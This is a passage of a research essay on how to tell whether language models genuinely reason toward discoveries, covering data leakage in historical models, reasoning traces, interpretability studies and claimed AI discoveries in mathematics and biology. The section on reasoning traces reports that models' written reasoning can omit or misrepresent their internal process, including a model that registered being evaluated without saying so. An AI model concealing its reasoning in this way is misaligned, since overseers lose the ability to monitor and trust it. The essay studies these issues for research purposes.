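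Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that began before 1913. The library catalogue dated every volume by the year its series began, so volumes published much later passed the filter.

The problem is worse when books have no publication dates. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, tried to train a classical Chinese model on texts from before 1840, and first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This method assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection had very little from after 1644 but contained twentieth-century material, and the model explained an old word for a train as "what is now called a train". Liu then redated and cleaned the books, but a search for signs of later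 writing that the cleaning rules had not used still found later text, including 2,741 notes by the 1924 editor of a medical classic.

Relative to a modern model, Liu's final model had 38% higher surprise on events after 1840 than on events up to 1820. But none of his tests on the model detected the later text he knew was in its training data. Surprise seems to measure how well the training data covers a period, so a few stray books, or a single footnote containing the crucial idea, would hardly affect it.

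Fine-tuning can introduce modern ideas even if the books a model was trained on contain none. To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues had one version of Claude grade its answers and another hold practice conversations with it. They admit that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically, and an early version spoke in numbered lists like those in internet articles after this training. GPT-1900's fine-tuning used answers that a modern model had written freely. Luo and colleagues avoided this by limiting TypewriterLM's practice answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and human reviewers then checked them for later knowledge.

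### Does scarce data set a limit?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a language model could not have found general relativity even with a clean training cutoff. Like Hassabis, he works at Google DeepMind. He begins with two ways a model might find the theory.

One is induction, which he describes as finding patterns in data. Einstein had very little data that called for a new theory of gravity. Newton's theory fitted almost every observation, and the one known anomaly was a slow shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers blamed an unseen planet, Vulcan, the kind of hypothesis that had worked for Neptune. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce. The measurements that confirmed Einstein's theory, such as the bending of starlight by the sun, were made only after he published it.

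The other is deduction. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive the equations of general relativity from Einstein's principles, but nobody could deduce the principles themselves, because they are the premises. Einstein reached the most important one, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, by imagining a person falling from a roof who feels no gravity. Zahavy calls this step abduction. He holds that it depended on simulating physical experience, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of abduction because they lack such experience.

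The history supports the claim that Einstein did not find his theory by fitting a curve to many measurements. But data was as scarce for him as it would be for a language model, so the scarcity isn't evidence of a limit on language models. It shows that whoever finds the theory must do something other than fit measurements. To conclude that a language model can't do this, Zahavy has to assume that a system trained by induction can perform only induction and deduction, but how a network is trained doesn't settle what it computes.

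Einstein also had a fact to explain. Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate. Newton's theory doesn't explain this equality, but it is a matter of course if gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so the case fits Peirce's schema closely. Einstein said that his idea gave this "uncommonly peculiar" law a deep physical meaning. One well-established surprising fact can be enough for abduction, and this one was already in print.

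A language model would also have more to work with than measurements. Zahavy supports his argument with a network that learned planets' orbits without finding Newton's law, but that network was given only positions. A model trained on the books of the period would also have been given physicists' arguments about what those positions meant. Zahavy concedes that an AI could plausibly notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He also says that the ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five pairs of grids, already require an abductive leap. If so, a model that solves them can make the logical part of the leap, and his argument then rests on the claim that physical experience is necessary.

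His evidence for that claim is mostly Einstein's own account, in which words seemed to play no role in his thinking. This describes how one person made the discovery, but doesn't show that it could only be made that way. Readers can follow the argument about the falling person from a few sentences. We don't know whether a system that knows the world only through text could write those sentences first, and a historical model is a reasonable way to investigate that.

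Hassabis's 1911 cutoff is also too late to test Zahavy's claim, which needs a cutoff before 1907. Einstein had the idea of the falling person that year, so a model with a 1911 cutoff might have read about the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. The remaining work was mostly a long search for the right equations, which Zahavy compares to what current AI systems do. A model could therefore pass Hassabis's test without making the leap that Zahavy thinks impossible.

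### What a failure or a success would mean

The existing historical models would almost certainly fail such a test, and their failure would be only weak evidence about larger ones. On an easy set of school science questions, most with four options, TypewriterLM scores 43% and talkie 56%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of talkie's weights, scores 77%. Suppose a large enough language model could discover the equivalence principle, but one like talkie would still fail 99 times in 100. If there is a structural limit and no language model could discover it, talkie would fail every time. A failure would therefore favour the structural limit by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

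Some of the gap comes from the style of the questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote common-sense questions in older English, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Language also matters, because these historical models were trained mainly on English text, while Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering wrote in German.

Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web, and it could serve as a better control. If the twin can't explain the equivalence principle after training on modern accounts of it, nobody should expect talkie to invent it. A tester could also give talkie the principle and ask what follows. If it can't work out that gravity should bend light, its failure to propose the principle may reflect a general weakness in physics. Levine and colleagues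 estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. These tests should be more informative with a model that capable.

A success would need a different check, because ideas often circulate before the discovery that makes them famous. Hla's later model, *GPT-1905*, has learned about Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron. Planck used packets of energy in 1900 to explain the glow of hot objects, so a model that proposed packets of light might be extending an idea from its training data. That would still be an achievement, since Einstein did much the same, but it would be a smaller step than inventing quanta from nothing. The tester would have to search the training data for the idea under any name, much as Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates.

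The tester also has to specify in advance what counts as the discovery. Before 1905, physicists already had an equation for how the time coordinate changes for a moving observer, and Henri Poincaré called the result "fictitious time". Einstein said that it was simply time, so two clocks in relative motion really will disagree. A model with a 1904 cutoff could have copied the equation, but it would have gone beyond Poincaré if it predicted that the clocks would disagree and gave Einstein's reason for it. The prediction should also appear in most of the model's answers, because otherwise the tester could read a thousand answers and do the model's selecting for it by keeping the one that resembles Einstein's.

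## Reasoning traces and model internals

The tests described so far are based on a model's answers, but several processes can lead to the same answer. Researchers can also examine the process itself by reading the model's reasoning trace or measuring the activity inside the network as it runs. A trace is easy to read but may not describe what produced the answer. Researchers need further tools to interpret the internal activity, which did produce the answer but consists of long lists of numbers.

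### What models write before they answer

As well as scoring answers, Salimi and colleagues analysed the traces that models wrote in AbductionBench. A language model split each trace into steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored the result on thirteen descriptors, such as how many of the observations the trace uses and when it commits to an answer. These are some of the averages for three of the larger models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

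| Descriptor | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that help to reach the right answer | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Right explanation still under consideration | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Observations covered | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Thoroughness of comparison | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Variety of hypotheses | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Movement from evidence to hypothesis | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Point of commitment | 0.50 | 0.50 |

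The first two rows are not very informative, because the judge scored them against the answer key, and a trace that ends with the wrong suspect will naturally contain few steps that help to identify the right one. In the next two rows, which don't depend on the key, traces with correct answers used more of the observations and compared the hypotheses more thoroughly, as one would expect if comparison helps. But the gaps are modest, and an easy case would make a model more likely both to cover the evidence and to answer correctly.

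The last two rows show almost no difference. Traces that go through the evidence first and commit late are about as likely to reach the wrong explanation as other traces. Traces with wrong answers also contained more hedging and backtracking around the middle, so in these data, hedging and backtracking usually did not mean that the model was correcting a mistake.

Within each dataset, accuracy was lower when traces were longer. For two of the three models, long traces were less accurate than direct answers. Hard questions tend to produce long traces, so this doesn't show that long deliberation reduces accuracy. Suppose that writing out the steps raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on easy questions, where traces are short, and from 20% to 30% on hard ones, where traces are long. With equal numbers of each, direct answers average 50% and long traces score 30%, even though writing out the steps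 helped on both kinds of question. Salimi and colleagues sampled three traces for each question, so comparing the longer and shorter traces for the same question would hold difficulty constant.

### When evidence arrives in stages

Most benchmarks supply all the evidence at once, so they cannot test whether a model revises its explanation. To test this, Salimi and colleagues adapted AthenaBench, a cybersecurity benchmark with 57 cases in which the model must name the group behind a set of attacks. They split each case's 15 to 25 pieces of evidence into four to six batches. After each batch, the model named one group, and it could still see all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers. They tested eight models on 50 cases each.

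In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. The published accuracy figures imply that its first answer was wrong in 326 runs, and that it ended with the right one in only seven of those. In two other runs, it switched from the right answer to a wrong one. The smallest model changed its answer more often, in 48% of its runs, but never named the right group.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence. That may be true, but keeping an answer is a mistake only if the later evidence favours another group and the model knows enough about that group to recognise it. The first batches of evidence described the group's profile and motivation, and the later ones listed its techniques and past incidents. A model that doesn't recognise a group from its profile might learn little from techniques that other groups also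 use. Giving the model all the evidence at once would help separate these possibilities, because a large rise in accuracy would mean the staging caused the failure. Reversing the order of the batches would also help, because an anchored model would then reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Salimi and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning or set it to the minimum, so the result may not hold for models that reason before each answer.

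In the interactive tasks, the model decides what to ask or test. Episodes that began with a relevant question were more likely to end with the right answer. As the episodes went on, the share of relevant actions fell from 52% to 25% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because only the harder episodes reach the later steps.

The definition of relevance is also a problem. The judge compared each action with the correct answer, so it could mark down a question meant to rule out another diagnosis. A doctor who asks a feverish patient about recent travel is right to check for malaria, even if the patient turns out to have flu. We would also expect a good first question from a model that recognised the disease from the opening complaint and asked about another of its symptoms. The link between good first questions and correct diagnoses is therefore weak evidence that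 a model compared possible diagnoses rather than recognised a familiar pattern.

### The case for traces, and what they leave out

Nwadike and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge reasoning by its trace. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. They use "reasoning" to mean a search of no fixed length, which a single pass cannot in general carry out. Writing out steps overcomes this limit because the model can record a partial result, read it back and continue. They cite a theoretical result that, in an idealised setting, a transformer that writes t(n) steps on an input of length n can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine t(n) steps. They propose marking the trace for validity (whether its steps support the conclusion) and faithfulness (whether it reflects the process that produced the answer).

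If this is right, a model that solves a long enough problem must do some of the work in its text. Consistent with this, AbductionBench reports that Qwen 3.5 4B scored 13% on a set of formal logic problems when it answered directly and 68% when it wrote out its steps, so the steps helped on that task. But many explanatory problems are short. A model might be able to compare the four causes in the car puzzle within a single pass, settle on a diagnosis internally, and write the comparison afterwards.

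A tester can check a reasoning trace for omissions by adding a detail to the prompt that should not affect the answer but might. For example, the car puzzle could mention that the driver's neighbour suspects the starter. If this remark makes the model switch its answer to the starter, but the trace discusses only the click and the headlights, the trace has omitted the reason for the switch. Across many puzzles, the tester can measure faithfulness as the share of changed answers whose traces mention the remark.

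Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, warn that written reasoning often misrepresents a model's internal process. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models to translate internal activity into text. One model describes the activity in words, the other tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone, and training rewards both when the reconstruction is close. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. In a test of explanation, a model that treats a puzzle as an exam may therefore look for a trick answer without mentioning why.

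Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the traces of GPT-6 Astra are less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A short trace from such a model is weaker evidence that the model made no comparison, and a long trace is less likely to be complete.

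### Tracing a diagnosis inside Claude

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method, circuit tracing, has four steps:

1. They train a replacement model that approximates much of the original's computation with 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable concept.
2. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of which features raised or lowered the activity of others and of the output.
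3. They remove the unimportant connections and group related features by hand.
4. They suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the answer depended on an intermediate step that the model never wrote. But the graph also contained a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

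The main medical prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model must name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were disturbed vision and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

The word "preeclampsia" is not in the prompt, but features for it became active before the model answered. Their strongest input came from features for pregnancy, followed by features for blood pressure. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were active at the same time. The preeclampsia features activated features for other signs of the disease, including the two that the model was most likely to name.

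The team then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for its other signs became inactive, and the most likely question changed to one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This shows that the internal diagnosis helped cause the question. It also shows that the model had a second diagnosis that could replace the first, which no one could have learned from the original answer.

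The experiment doesn't establish that the model compared the two diseases. Pregnancy, high blood pressure and abdominal pain appear together in many descriptions of preeclampsia, so this familiar pattern could have activated the model's features for preeclampsia and then those for its other symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues call the case simple, with "textbook" symptoms. They describe an intervention on the leading diagnosis but none on the alternative. Intervening on the alternative would have tested more directly whether it affected the choice of question.

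Lindsey and colleagues give three more medical examples. In one, the model asks a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. That question would be an excellent way to distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies in which the heart's blood supply is blocked or reduced. Features for both diagnoses were active, but those for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from the man's symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, and they note that it might simply have been influenced by the danger of acute coronary syndrome.

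Other experiments examined why Claude declines to answer some questions. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays, Claude says that it doesn't know. Features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When researchers boosted the familiar-name features, the model named a sport, apparently at random. Similar suppression may explain why the model, without any intervention, credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write. His name was familiar, but the requested fact was missing. If diagnosis works the same way, a model might settle on an explanation because the symptoms are familiar, even when none of its candidate explanations fits them.

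Four medical prompts are far too few to estimate how often a model reasons this way, and they are not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from those successes. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, so a graph cannot explain why the model connected one symptom with another.

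### From complete explanations to readable text

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. Its long-term aim was to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. Lindsey writes in his December 2026 update that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems.

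The Jacobian lens, a newer tool, estimates from a network's internal activity which words the model is ready to use, whether or not it writes them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the concepts the lens detects form a small, privileged part of the model's activity. The model can report these concepts, change them on request and reason with them, while much more processing happens automatically. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes, as a preliminary result, an improved lens that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

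A lens could show whether a model represents "starter" before it answers "battery". In a multiple-choice question that would mean little, because the options already mention the starter. The result would be more informative if a rival explanation still appeared after the tester removed the options.

Finding intermediate concepts isn't enough to show explanatory reasoning, because plain recall involves them too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model that retrieved "flat battery" from a forum post might therefore also show activity for cold, voltage and headlights. Text translations need caution too, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training does not directly reward faithful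 descriptions, which is why they checked their findings with other methods. A description such as "weighing a flat battery against a failed starter" would be a hypothesis that the tester would still have to test by intervening on the model.

### What a comparison would look like inside a model

An obvious place to look for comparison is competition between the answers, but every language model has that. Just before it responds, the network gives each possible answer *j* a score *z<sub>j</sub>* and converts the scores into probabilities:

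$$P(j)=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the only options are a flat battery, a failed starter and thick oil, with scores of 3, 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If an experimenter removes the flat battery option, the starter's probability rises to 73%, although its score is still 2. The runner-up would become the most likely option even if the scores came entirely from familiarity, so the change from disturbed vision to decreased appetite is weak evidence of comparison. The same arithmetic weakens the earlier behavioural check of adding a strong rival to the list, since any option with a high score lowers the probability of the others.

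The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. If each score were the logarithm of P(H<sub>j</sub>)P(E | H<sub>j</sub>), they would give identical results. Explanatory reasoning therefore differs from a shortcut in how the network computes the scores. A model that follows a familiar pattern goes straight from "dim lights" to "battery", while one that compares explanations would have to represent how each fault would affect the lights, and its scores would depend on whether that effect matched the observation.

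Experimenters could test for this with a swap like the one from Texas to California. They would look for features representing that one battery feeds both the starter and the headlights, and replace those features with ones from a prompt about a van that has a separate battery for its lights. Dim lights would no longer be evidence about the battery that starts the engine, so a model that works from consequences should become less confident that this battery is flat and more confident that the starter is faulty. If the model links dim lights directly with a flat battery, the swap should make little difference.

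A similar swap would show whether a rival diagnosis influences the model's choice of question. Experimenters could replace the gallbladder features with features for migraine. Migraine can also disturb vision, so a question about vision would be less useful for distinguishing it from preeclampsia than a test for protein in the urine. A model that compares the diseases should therefore become more likely to ask about protein. If the model only lists the signs of its leading diagnosis, its question should stay the same.

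Either result would need to be checked against a model known to retrieve its answers. The experimenters could train a copy of the model on the test questions until it recalled the answers, then repeat the swaps on that copy. If the copy responded in the same way, the response would not distinguish comparison from retrieval.

The Dallas example suggests that many results would be mixed, with a comparison and a shortcut both contributing to the same answer. Experimenters could block each route in turn and measure how much the probability of the answer falls. They would need about 100 readable cases to estimate, within ten percentage points, how often the comparison matters. At the 2025 study's success rate of about one in four, they would have to trace about 400 prompts, and the readable cases might not be typical of the rest.

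## Discoveries made with AI in practice

If a discovery made with AI is genuine, the model's training data cannot have contained the answer, because nobody knew it. But it is difficult to establish that nobody knew, and then to work out what kind of reasoning the discovery took.

### Erdős problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems that were still unsolved when he died. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Britain, tracks them on a public website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in a since-deleted post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025) reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marked a problem as open if he didn't personally know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and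 found papers that already contained solutions.

The searches were useful, since an old solution may be in a paper on another subject that uses different terminology. But GPT-5 had looked the answers up. Anyone who announces a discovery can make the same mistake of treating a known solution as new, because "nobody has solved this" usually means that the people who checked don't know of a solution. The risk is greatest for obscure problems, since a proof of a famous conjecture is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed for decades.

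### Proofs that did not exist before

The mathematical results of 2026 concern famous problems. In May an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid have 12 such pairs, and a large square grid has about 2*n*. Erdős knew of arrangements with more pairs, but he conjectured that for large *n* the number always stays below *n*<sup>1.01</sup>, or *n* to any other fixed power above 1. The refutation means that some arrangements exceed such a bound.

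On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that the problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. An internal Claude model found a counterexample.

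The models could not have retrieved these results, because there were no finished proofs to find. A lookup table or a near copy would have had practically no chance of passing, so the likelihood ratio against simple retrieval is enormous. The models could still draw on decades of published methods and partial results, but a fair test allows that, just as it allowed Adams and Leverrier to use Newton's theory. For the Riemann hypothesis, it is less clear how much of the reasoning was the model's. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

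### Conjecture on the way to a proof

A proof's conclusion follows necessarily from its premises. Unlike someone making an inference to the best explanation, a mathematician with a proof doesn't need to ask whether a rival claim would account for the evidence better.

Finding a proof can involve guessing at an explanation. Someone who adds up the odd numbers gets 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and may guess that the totals are always squares. They may soon see a good reason for this, which is that each new odd number is an L-shaped border that turns a square of dots into the next larger square. This resembles Peirce's step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising. Guesses based on a pattern can also be wrong. The formula *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

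The models may have made and compared many conjectures of this sort. A finished proof leaves out the ones that failed, so it's weak evidence about how the model chose among them. A proof checker also reduces the need to choose well. If each attempt at a lemma has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, which the checker will identify. Biologists have no equivalent checker. They may need weeks in a laboratory to test one hypothesis, and the result may still fit several others.

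People had also stated the main question in each case. For the invariant subspace problem, the model had to determine which of two answers was right, but it did not have to identify something that needed explaining.

### Repeats beside a known enzyme

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's first result in biology. The company's scientists gave Claude one instruction, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 sessions. In each task, one agent planned and did the work while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and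 filed 19 reports for people to read.

In one reported discovery, an agent on a side investigation was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase in a virus that infects bacteria, and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern is an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced units, each about 200 letters of DNA long. It resembles the array in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the units supply guides that direct an enzyme to its target. Anthropic named the new family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

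In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they consider this more than a fast database search. An ordinary search program sorts sequences by features its designers chose beforehand, so it misses other kinds of anomalies, which until now human experts have had to spot. Yoon and colleagues also trace Claude's recognition of the repeats to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent found the pattern in the sequence it was given, though it doesn't explain why the agent judged the pattern worth pursuing.

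In Peirce's terms, the agents found a surprising fact, but the hypothesis that would explain it is still missing. In published data from one virus, short RNAs copied from the array made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the array probably has a function. Yoon and colleagues suggest that these RNAs direct the enzyme. But they have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, which could have some other function.

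Several biologists regard that missing part as the harder one. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) cites one biologist's widely shared post saying that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota as saying that the results don't provide "a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening". Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing". These judgements are compatible, since explanatory work starts with an intriguing anomaly.

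### The earlier finding in Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already found the same thing. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026) reports that he had worked on the enzyme system for four years and had given Claude important findings during that time. According to Recul, his private Claude account held dissertation drafts and his analyses of such systems. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, but thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

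Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times carried as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave only high-level guidance. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin sees more human input. He told CNN that such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", and pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

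Who found ART first and whether Claude retrieved it are separate questions. If Mestre's team described the system years ago but none of their text was in Claude's training data, the agents still found it independently. Outsiders can't compare Mestre's work with Claude's while his is unpublished, and they can't search Claude's training data either. An experiment could help without access to either. Anthropic could replace the array with ordinary DNA, leave the enzyme's gene in place and run the agent again. An agent that reads the sequence should report no repeats, while one that recalls an earlier description might mention them anyway.

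Human direction is easier to vary. People chose this enzyme family, already knowing that its members often work with partner proteins and RNAs made from nearby DNA, and they decided which of the 19 reports to test. Repeating the search with vaguer instructions or a different enzyme family would show how much the original choice contributed. It would also help to know how many of the other 18 reports were good leads. One good lead in 19 may be an excellent result for a day's search, but it means people did much of the selecting.

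### Scientists rate hypotheses drawn from their own papers

A single success can't show how good a model's hypotheses usually are. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI proposals rated by the scientists best placed to judge them, those who had written about the same puzzles. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each preprint's central puzzle, background and hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle or background that gave the hypotheses away, then had 26 language models propose explanations or predictions from what remained. Each scientist rated five proposals for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

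Preprint authors rated proposals that resembled their own hypotheses as more probable and less novel, and were more willing to pursue them. In deciding what to pursue, they gave probability more than twice as much weight as novelty. These preferences make the ratings a poor guide to whether a model reasoned. The authors had already done the research, so they would naturally find a hypothesis more probable if it matched their findings. A model could also produce such a match by recalling the preprint. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv, the large preprint server, because its full text is common in training data, but they acknowledge they can't rule out contamination.

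Their main finding is that every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, much less often than the papers' authors did. The authors had proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and in 90.6% of those cases no model did. That matters for explanatory reasoning because "there is no effect here" is often a serious rival explanation, and a model that never generates it cannot choose it. The gap is small in absolute terms, though, because a model that never proposed a null hypothesis would differ from the authors on only about eight papers in a thousand.

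Hypotheses from reasoning models were as varied as the scientists' own, but those from models that don't reason before answering clustered together. A serious limitation of the survey is that participants knew the proposals came from AI. More senior scientists were less willing to pursue the proposals even when they rated them equally novel, feasible and probable, and we can't tell whether they would have felt the same about a colleague's ideas.

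### Can a model recognise a new idea?

Reading thousands of hypotheses takes a lot of expert time, so many developers have another model judge whether their system's ideas are new. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six such judges at Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle. They started with two groups of papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The first group had 154 highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The second had 145 poorly rated papers whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised, according to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, which gives both group sizes. The team also paired each of the 154 original ideas with one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written after seeing only the name of a research area.

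The judges' verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the question. One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. On the pairs with a generated idea, GPT-5.4 was 52.6 percentage points less accurate with the second prompt and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so these changes show that the judge made errors whether or not the answer key is correct.

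The answer key affects the accuracy figures because Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every generated idea was less novel than its human counterpart. They had a professor of computer science check 30 pairs, mostly ones the strongest judge had got wrong, without knowing the source of each idea. The professor preferred the human idea every time. The assumption therefore looks sound, but it introduces a possible surface cue. If a prompt mentions conference reviewers, a judge can pick the idea that looks more like a real submission without assessing its novelty. The prompts had the same kind of effect after the team rewrote all the ideas in one format, so writing style is an unlikely explanation, though the choice of topic could still reveal the source.

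Access to earlier papers helped the judges less than one would expect. In one case, a judge agreed with the reviewers that an idea was novel, but dismissed it as a combination after being shown one paper on each of its two components. In another, a judge first correctly identified an idea as an unoriginal mixture of known methods, then called it novel because none of the retrieved papers contained the whole mixture. A stronger system built on GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, did not outperform the better simple judges. A judge has to find related work and also decide how much of the idea that work already contains.

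Other studies suggest that models tend not to reject ideas. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) found that models avoid the verdict "not novel" and look for some novelty even where there is none. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, model judges rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored the AI-written hypotheses 6.67 and the authors' 4.36 on a nine-point scale. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports that models rated AI-written research questions as highly novel, while experts preferred questions reconstructed from real papers. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that models tend towards "medium novelty" even when their own written reasoning supports a different verdict. The study's correction for this improved their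 judgements by 22% on average.

Another model's judgment is weak evidence that a new system has more novel ideas. When Sternlicht and colleagues used model judges to compare the ideas of stronger and weaker systems, changing the prompt moved the stronger system's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. Experts are better judges, but they can also disagree or overlook earlier work, as the Erdős episode showed.

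### Sutton and Collins

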